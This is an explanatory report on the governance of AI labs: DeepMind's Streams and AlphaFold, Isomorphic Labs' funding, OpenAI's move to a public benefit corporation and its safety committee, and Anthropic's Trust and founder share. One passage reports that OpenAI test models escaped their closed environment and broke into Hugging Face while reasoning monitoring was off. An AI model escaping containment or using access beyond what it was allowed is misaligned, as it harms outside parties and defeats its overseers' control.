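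Staff did get better at noticing the condition. They missed 33 of 266 cases (12.4%) before the launch and 8 of 242 (3.3%) afterwards. The median time to stop or adjust drugs that could harm the kidneys fell from 207.5 minutes to 145. Specialists typically reviewed an alert within 12 minutes.

These improvements are credible, but it is difficult to say how much the app contributed to them. The Royal Free introduced a specialist response team and a treatment protocol along with the app, and the researchers collected these measurements only at the Royal Free, so they had no equivalent figures from Barnet for comparison. The period before the launch also included part of a winter, when patients with kidney injury die more often. Several of the paper's authors, including DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, worked for the company, but the paper concludes that the app's effect on patients' health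 remained uncertain.

A companion paper, *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, offered one possible explanation for the weak result. An alert may come too late to prevent harm once kidney injury is well established. If so, doctors would need a warning before the injury happened, which DeepMind's researchers were already trying to provide with machine learning.

Tomašev and colleagues (2019) published *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* in *Nature* on 31 July 2019, the same day as the Royal Free evaluation. They used de-identified records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Their model predicted 55.8% of the episodes of kidney injury that occurred in hospital, and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis, up to 48 hours ahead. It gave two false alerts for every true one.

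A doctor using this model would therefore have found one alert in three to be right and had no warning of 44% of cases. That accuracy might be acceptable if doctors respond to an alert by ordering a second blood test, but perhaps not if they stop a drug that the patient needs. The study couldn't show whether the alerts would do more good than harm, because the researchers ran the model on old records and no doctor acted on its predictions. Only about 6% of the patients were women, so the study was also weak evidence of how the model would perform in an ordinary hospital.

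The Royal Free never used the prediction model in Streams. Around November 2019, a few months after the two papers appeared, the hospital stopped using the app to detect kidney injury. Google announced in 2021 that it would retire Streams, and the Royal Free had stopped using it altogether by 31 January 2023.

### AlphaFold, from open release to restricted access

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind could develop it without a hospital. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one structure in a laboratory could take years. DeepMind trained its system on the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of structures that scientists around the world had been adding to since the 1970s. In late 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

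DeepMind gave away most of its work on AlphaFold. It published the method and the code in July 2021 and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put predicted structures into a free database, which held more than 200 million of them within a year. At first DeepMind allowed only non-commercial use of the trained model, but it lifted that restriction in early 2022, so drug companies could use the model as freely as universities.

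Alphabet launched Isomorphic Labs in November 2021, with Hassabis as its chief executive. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic developed together and described in *Nature* in May 2024, can predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Most medicines are small molecules, so predicting how they fit with proteins is the ability a drug designer would most want to have and to keep from competitors.

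This time DeepMind did not release the code. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, for non-commercial work, and at first for only ten predictions a day. The site accepted a short list of common small molecules, so scientists could not use it to test a newly designed drug. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of science research, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. Kohli was giving commerce as a reason for what the lab published, an influence that usually has to be inferred.

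Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter to *Nature* protesting that they could not check or build on the work. The journal normally expects authors to make their code available, and one of its reviewers, Roland Dunbrack, said he had asked for it without success. *Nature*'s editors defended the exception, partly because they wanted to continue publishing research from private companies, which might otherwise keep it secret.

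Days after publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper, DeepMind responded to the protest by promising to release the model for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, and academics could apply for the trained model. Scientists could then test the paper's claims, but drug companies still could not use AlphaFold 3. Academic groups soon built similar models without that restriction, such as Boltz-1 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

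Isomorphic has built its own successor to AlphaFold 3, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), and has kept it proprietary. According to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, the company published a technical report on it in February 2026. IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the protein and drug combinations least like its training data. It also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, which helps chemists choose which compounds to make.

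### Isomorphic's money, partners and missing trials

Isomorphic raised $600 million from outside investors in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026, a total of $7.7 billion (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026). The venture capital firms Greenoaks and Sequoia led the latest round. The other investors include Alphabet, investment funds from Abu Dhabi and Singapore, and the UK Sovereign AI Fund, which gives the British state a financial interest in the company's success (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

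Drug companies have paid much less than investors so far. Eli Lilly signed up in January 2024 and paid $45 million at the start, less than 1% of what investors have put in. It will owe up to $1.7 billion more if its projects succeed. Novartis joined in the same month and expanded its agreement a year later, and Johnson & Johnson followed in January 2026. The newest partner is MSD, the American drug maker Merck. Under the terms Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 19 November, MSD supplies some of its private data and Isomorphic designs molecules against one cancer target. MSD then runs the trials, sells any resulting drug and pays Isomorphic royalties.

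Isomorphic also designs its own drugs for cancer and immune disorders, and plans to license them to larger companies after early trials, according to Fortune (2025). None has reached a trial. Hassabis first aimed to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of 2025, but Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026) reported that the target had slipped to the end of 2026. In late November the company said only that it was "gearing up for clinical trials".

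Investors nevertheless valued Isomorphic at a reported $50 billion, more than the established drug maker Biogen. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, a column by David Wainer of *The Wall Street Journal*, argues that investors have misjudged what makes drug development hard. Most drugs that fail in trials bind well to their targets, but the target doesn't drive the disease, and a better molecule can't fix that. Researchers could also check AlphaFold's predictions against known structures, whereas drug designers have to test a drug in patients and wait for the results, sometimes for years.

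Wainer's argument is a good reason to doubt Hassabis's suggestion that AI could help to solve all diseases within a decade. It is a weaker argument against the company, which could do very well by designing better drugs for targets that biologists already understand. Vas Narasimhan, Novartis's chief executive, expects AI to cut average development time from 12 years to about eight within a decade. He also hopes it will raise the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval from 8% to 12%, which would still leave 88% failing. Both changes would be large gains for the industry.

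Alphabet controls Isomorphic, at least for now. Hassabis has said that a full separation is "definitely" possible, according to The Daily Upside's *AI Drug Designer Isomorphic Details Lofty Plans for $2.1B in New Funding*. He stepped back from DeepMind partly because he wanted more time for Isomorphic, according to CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI a z Evropy chtějí změnit*.

### Who could object

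Because Streams depended on records that belonged to a public health service, the ICO could investigate it, the National Data Guardian could dispute the legal reasoning behind it, and a hospital could refuse a contract. But the legal demands fell on the hospital, and the patients, whose privacy was at stake, had the fewest practical ways to act. The research was fairly open by comparison. DeepMind's staff helped to publish an evaluation that gave their product little support, and a journal published the prediction method, although the veterans' records behind it rightly stayed private.

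Unlike the Royal Free's records, AlphaFold's training data was already public and contained no confidential patient information, so DeepMind did not need permission to use it. The argument over the Royal Free's records went on for years. The scientists who objected to the terms for AlphaFold 3 had no legal rights in the matter, but they got most of what they asked for within six months because DeepMind wanted their respect and wanted to publish in *Nature*.

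Isomorphic can raise billions and sign up drug companies without letting outside scientists run its IsoDDE model, and it receives data from partners such as MSD under private contracts, so scientists who want access to the model have little to bargain with. Patients will have more say than they had over Streams, because the company needs a regulator's approval to begin a trial and informed consent from each participant.

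## OpenAI: from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as an independent nonprofit and has since had to decide how much independence to give up to raise money from investors. In 2019 it added a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns. In October 2025 it replaced that company with a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group, which has no such limit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business, largely because two state attorneys general insisted on it.

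### The capped-profit company

By 2019 OpenAI's directors had concluded that donations would never cover their plans. Microsoft was willing to invest $1 billion, so the directors moved the business and its staff into a new company that, unlike the nonprofit, could take investment. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a legal study from Harvard, describes the terms that investors accepted.

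The nonprofit's directors ran the company and chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. The cap limited investors' profits, and OpenAI warned each of them in writing that the mission came before profit and that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion for 49% of the company, which suggests that it expected a financial return.

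OpenAI, which now had investors who wanted a financial return, also shortened its mission statement in 2019, dropping the founders' phrase about being free of any need to generate one.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fried and Reiter conclude from press accounts that the directors were also worried about how fast Altman was turning research into products, though personal friction may have played a part. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest.

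The directors acted within their legal powers, although Microsoft, which owned nearly half the company, learned of the decision only moments beforehand. When OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one of them replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. That reading was defensible given the terms investors had signed.

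However, the directors could not make anyone stay. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, and on 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Many of them owned part of OpenAI and stood to lose money if it collapsed. Sutskever signed the letter, as did Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive three days earlier. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman returned, every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

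### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a PBC with ordinary, uncapped shares. The nonprofit would have kept a "significant" stake but lost control. According to Fried and Reiter, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing the capped company. That condition explains why the cap would end, but not fully why the nonprofit had to give up control. Fried and Reiter infer that OpenAI also hoped to reduce the power of directors who had nearly destroyed the company a year earlier.

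The plan needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates and holds charitable assets. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control but that the company would still remove the cap on investors' returns. Both offices let the restructuring proceed in October 2025, with conditions.

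SoftBank and the other investors got the uncapped shares they wanted. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose, put safety first and stayed in California (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

### What the Foundation can do

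The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the Foundation's powers. The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also dismiss them. Fried and Reiter found in the company's charter that the other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, but the Foundation then fills the empty seats.

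OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, merge, sell major assets or create new shares whose holders can vote for directors. It must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and research access that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC.

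Unlike DeepMind's reported ethics agreement with Google, these promises can be enforced by an outside party. OpenAI cannot end the California memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute over it. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, and it pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review such a change.

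The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also make up the board of OpenAI Group, the company they are supposed to oversee. The nine are Bret Taylor (chair of both boards), Altman, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano serve only on the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists having two such directors within a year as a condition. OpenAI appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

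Several of the nine directors have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, notes that Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince run companies that use OpenAI's models. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model or AI system, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A separate contract gives the committee a right of approval over the company's actions "relating to safety and security". OpenAI has not published that contract or explained how broadly it interprets those words. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School said the deal envisioned a "pretty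 active role" for the committee.

OpenAI Group's charter also suspends a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance competing interests when directors decide safety and security issues. On those issues, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

### What the nonprofit gained and gave up

An investor who put $10 million into the old company under a cap of 100 times the investment could take out at most $1 billion. If the holding grew to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. If it grew to only $900 million, the nonprofit would get nothing from it.

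The Foundation exchanged its claim on profits above the cap for 26% of the new company, plus a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the company reaches a set valuation. When investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, a 26% stake would have been worth about $221 billion. But that valuation included $122 billion of new money. If OpenAI issued new shares for all of it, those shares made up 14.3% of the company and shrank every existing stake by the same proportion, reducing the Foundation's from 26% to 22.3%, which Not For Private Gain puts at about $190 billion.

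The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. It ended the year with $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing.

The OpenAI Foundation has spent little of its holdings so far. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, roughly 0.5% of its holdings. A private foundation would have to pay out 5%, or about $9.5 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation. It also has a practical excuse, since shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash. Its chosen causes, which include curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, fit the mission.

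The claim the Foundation gave up is harder to value. An investor who bought in at $852 billion would make a hundred times their money only if OpenAI became worth about $85 trillion. A cap that high would matter mainly for early investors, though OpenAI set the multiple at 100 only at first, and a lower one would take effect sooner. The old claim was therefore worth most if OpenAI built AGI and captured a large part of the world economy. Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. The more a reader believes that forecast, the more valuable the old claim should seem compared with the shares.

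The Foundation also lost some control. The directors who ran the old company appear to have had no duties to investors. Directors must still disregard investors' interests on safety and security, but in all other decisions, such as whether to sell advertising or how much compute to give ChatGPT, they must now weigh shareholders' returns against the mission.

### The Musk trial and the Hugging Face attack

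Elon Musk, who co-founded the nonprofit and left its board in 2018, sued Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming they had broken a founding agreement. He dropped that case in June and filed a similar one in August. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The settlement with the attorneys general stayed in place.

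The trial produced rare evidence about the safety committee. Kolter testified that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that it had held up others by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee can delay a product, but he did not explain what prompted the requests, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the risks were or how much money OpenAI gave up.

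Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. He described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. That description leaves out the committee's job of checking the company.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later, after a repair. It was not running its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests, and it took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

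The public does not know whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's explicit power is to halt a release, and OpenAI had not released the models involved in this safety failure, the worst known since the settlement. The committee's broader right of approval might cover testing, but that depends on the unpublished contract.

The committee may also be short of help, since its members are part-time directors and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had its own staff. Christiano, who joined it after the attack, led research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where the OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the settlement's first year, dismisses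 his appointment as the bare minimum. It was the minimum in number, but few people are better qualified to question OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and paused part of the training and testing of its next model, Astra, while it built stronger safeguards. Although the pause came only after the damage, it counts in OpenAI's favour because pausing slows a frontier lab relative to its rivals.

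It did not satisfy Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The lawsuit relies on a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and alleges that the company created a public nuisance. The court has not yet tested these allegations.

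### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Critics of OpenAI's structure usually expect its directors to give way to investors. Fried and Reiter, whose main precedent is an ice cream company, think the directors might also do too much.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The decision led to boycotts of Unilever, several American states sold its securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

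Fried and Reiter believe the same thing happened at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly wiped out the value of the investors' stakes, and afterwards Altman was still in charge while most of the directors and several safety-minded researchers had left. In both companies, the directors answered to nobody with money at stake. Fried and Reiter argue that the 2025 settlement largely recreates this arrangement, so the same thing could happen again.

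The two boards failed in different ways, though. Unilever had kept control of Ben & Jerry's finances and operations, which it used to bypass the directors. OpenAI's directors had full control of the company but lost because its employees were ready to leave. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors chosen by investors would have caused such a crisis. Their view is plausible, but any board that dismissed a popular chief executive without explaining why could face a similar revolt.

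The claim that OpenAI's directors made the company less safe is also weaker than the claim about Ben & Jerry's. Unilever made its deal with the licensee in direct response to the Ben & Jerry's directors' decision. For OpenAI, Fried and Reiter cite the later departures of Sutskever and Murati, but both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and they write only that the crisis "may well have" caused or hastened the exits. They also accept that the directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to safety. If they did, the episode is little evidence of what happens when directors act to protect safety.

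The Foundation's directors answer to some extent to the attorneys general, who can apparently intervene if the Foundation keeps company directors who act against the mission. Ben & Jerry's independent board had no comparable overseer. This oversight protects the public more than it protects investors, who still cannot replace the Foundation's board.

OpenAI's investors may have less recourse than the owner of Ben & Jerry's had. In late 2025, the brand's new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed term limits that forced out the board's chair and two other directors, who are challenging the change in court. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, can veto bylaw changes that would single out its shares for worse treatment.

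Fried and Reiter's argument therefore works well as a warning to investors, but it is thin evidence about safety because it rests on two companies, one of them an ice cream maker. Fried has also served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The paper does not settle whether society is better off with such directors at OpenAI. Fried told Gioino that the present directors were unlikely to do "anything crazy", but that a structure has to work for decades, including under other people.

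### Research after ChatGPT

In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI's total compute was growing so fast that this would soon be a much smaller share. Even so, *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

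Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get compute and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. The promise was only an announcement, and no outsider had the standing to enforce it. The 2025 settlement may not have helped. The directors must put the mission first on safety and security, but OpenAI has not said whether that includes the budget for safety research.

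*OpenAI Report Card* lists three more safety teams that OpenAI has since dissolved: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and, shortly before the Hugging Face attack, Preparedness. Members of a dissolved team may continue its work elsewhere in the company, but closing the team leaves fewer senior people whose only job is to argue for that work when compute is scarce.

The complaint later extended to research other than safety. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior staff had left as OpenAI put improving ChatGPT ahead of longer-term research. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this and said that foundational research still took up most of the company's compute.

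Both accounts could be accurate. Training a frontier model serves both research and ChatGPT, so OpenAI could have a large research budget and still leave little room for ideas that won't improve the product soon. According to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026), OpenAI also cut side projects such as the video generator Sora and built up a sales team to compete with Anthropic for customers who write software. Because Sora was itself a product, cutting it is evidence of commercial focus, not of a retreat from research.

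OpenAI has also changed how its tax filings describe its purpose. They used to refer to AI that "safely" benefits humanity, but the filing from around the time of the restructuring omitted "safely". *OpenAI Report Card* treats the omission as part of a retreat from safety. Fried told Gioino that the change was "not that consequential", because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

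Fried is right about the law. A description on a tax form does not override the company's charter, which makes the mission the only consideration on safety matters. The charter's statement of purpose also includes the word "safely", but only in a list of things the company may do, such as supporting efforts to develop the technology safely. The company's stated duty is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

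### Funding and the delayed listing

OpenAI announced on 9 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a draft of the Form S-1, the document a company needs to sell shares to the public, before outsiders can read it. In a statement reproduced in The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026), OpenAI said a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

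Price seems to have mattered too. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Altman called any valuation below $1 trillion a "nonstarter" and that advisers warned that technology shares were too volatile. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Altman told *Fortune* in September that OpenAI would not rush. OpenAI is now aiming for the first half of 2027.

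Private money has become harder to raise in the meantime. In September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, and it cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported the first $11 billion in early November, but OpenAI had not completed the round by the start of December. The lower valuation is still nearly 50% above March's.

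Investors are comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, which is worth about as much and loses far less. OpenAI responds that its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter and that 1.2 billion people use its products each week. Fewer than 100 million of them pay. The rest, more than a billion people, cost money to serve and bring in no subscription revenue. Early in 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. It has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026.

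Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure kept it from getting a reasonable price in a listing, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. In California, that request would go to the attorney general's office, which is now suing OpenAI. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will remain in force after a listing.

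## Anthropic: a safety trust, founder control and a stock market listing

Anthropic listed on the stock market before OpenAI, and it protects its mission differently. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote most of OpenAI's charter before leaving to found Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. They set up a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary investors rather than a nonprofit like OpenAI's, and in 2023 they gave a separate trust the right to choose some of its directors. When the company listed in November 2026, the founders acquired just over half of the shareholders' votes.

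### The Trust

Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic gave this as its reason for going beyond the PBC form when it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The general public can't negotiate terms with a company as its customers and suppliers can, although a dangerous AI model might harm people who have never dealt with its maker. Anthropic therefore created the trust as "a different kind of stockholder", which would choose directors with those people in mind.

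The Trust has seats for five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in the company. It is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). At first it chose one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The Trust also receives advance notice of some major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger loops, gives two examples: handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares.

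Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is still a trustee. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees in October 2026: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty.

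thezvi thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four made a career in AI safety, as Christiano had. It matters less when the trustees are choosing directors, which is their main job, than it would if they had to judge whether a particular model was dangerous. They would then depend heavily on what the company told them.

In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published two weeks after OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, an Anthropic spokesperson said the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. Meanwhile, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, was assuring worried investors and clients that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought it could.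 Hadfield had the better argument, because directors can normally dismiss a chief executive and the Trust was due to choose most of the directors.

### The share that was missing from the first draft

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its Form S-1 on 1 June 2026. In that draft, the founders had no special share, and the Trust controlled the company by choosing directors. A deal lawyer who compared all seven drafts for The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that a later amendment added the founders' share. By late September, Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

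The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from 26 October and has five classes of share:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the directors who make up a majority of the board, with a restriction on one seat | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
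| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |

Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that people who buy Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on. Amazon and Google hold large investments through non-voting Class N shares, which become Class A shares if the two companies sell them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund.

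Founders of technology companies often keep control in a similar way. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share. Founders usually hold a block of shares with extra votes, which shrinks as they sell. But Anthropic's Class F carries 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares the company issues, and each founder keeps a say in how it votes even after giving away 98% of their own shares. Each founder held between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares in September, some of them as options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they held about a tenth of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. If they did so today, they would own about 2% of Anthropic and still control the general vote.

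When the founders disagree, a majority normally decides how their 50.1% is voted, although some decisions need more. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, citing the final prospectus, explains that each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC. Any four of the seven can therefore direct the whole 50.1% when a simple majority is enough, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If there is no majority, Libnanews reports, Class F generally divides in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided that enough Class A holders take part. This is the proportional voting that The Legal 500 describes. If Class A holders backed a proposal by 60 to 40, Class F would also split 60 to 40, and the Class A result would stand.

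Seven founders voting yes or no cannot tie, so Class A holders would decide the outcome only if a founder abstained or had left, or if the decision needed more than a simple majority. Even then, the founders' own Class A shares would count.

Class F has no fixed expiry date, but it depends on at least three of the seven founders keeping a minimum number of shares, according to the report that Business Standard relayed. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes the share back for nothing after a further 450 days. Founder control could last about 18 months after most of the founders had gone. Once the share is gone, Class A holders would elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose, and the Trust would keep its own powers. The board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls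 powerful AI?*, which would slow a hostile takeover.

### Seven seats on the board

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. According to the Associated Press story in Boston 25 News, however, the Trust elects only three by itself. The other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

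Nasdaq normally requires a listed company's nominating committee to consist of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its committee. She therefore has a say in who fills the deciding seat on the board that oversees her work.

The Trust appears to have lost some power here. loops read the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, before the listing, and found four seats for the Trust's directors but did not mention any need for consent. A private voting agreement may have limited the Trust's choices even then. The Trust had made little use of its majority. Its fourth appointee, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, joined in April. Another director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the Trust had not filled his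 seat by October. For most of the year, Anthropic prepared for its listing with three Trust-appointed directors, three others and a rule that gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

The trust's main power is to appoint directors, so it weakens itself when it leaves a board seat empty for five months. The trustees may have had trouble finding someone without conflicts of interest, and loops suspects that Kreps left because of such a conflict.

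### If the Trust wanted to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that the trustees think too dangerous to release, and the founders want it on sale next month.

The trustees cannot order the company to delay a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic tells investors the Trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees can advise the company and talk to the directors they elected, but those directors might not get to decide either. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for executives to defer to the board on such a release. OpenAI's safety committee, by comparison, has written authority to halt a release.

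If the board did take up the question, a majority of all seven directors would be four votes. The Trust can be fairly sure of three, because it can replace any of its own three directors who hesitates. The founders can do the same with their three. The seventh director would then have the deciding vote, and neither side can replace that person alone. The Trust would need the nominating committee's consent to remove the director, and the founders would need the Trust to nominate a successor.

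An empty seventh seat would suit the founders better, because a board divided three against three could not stop the executives from going ahead with the release. The Trust's three directors also could not dismiss Dario Amodei without a fourth vote. The founders could delay a model more easily than the Trust could, because the executives could decline to release it even if the Trust opposed the delay.

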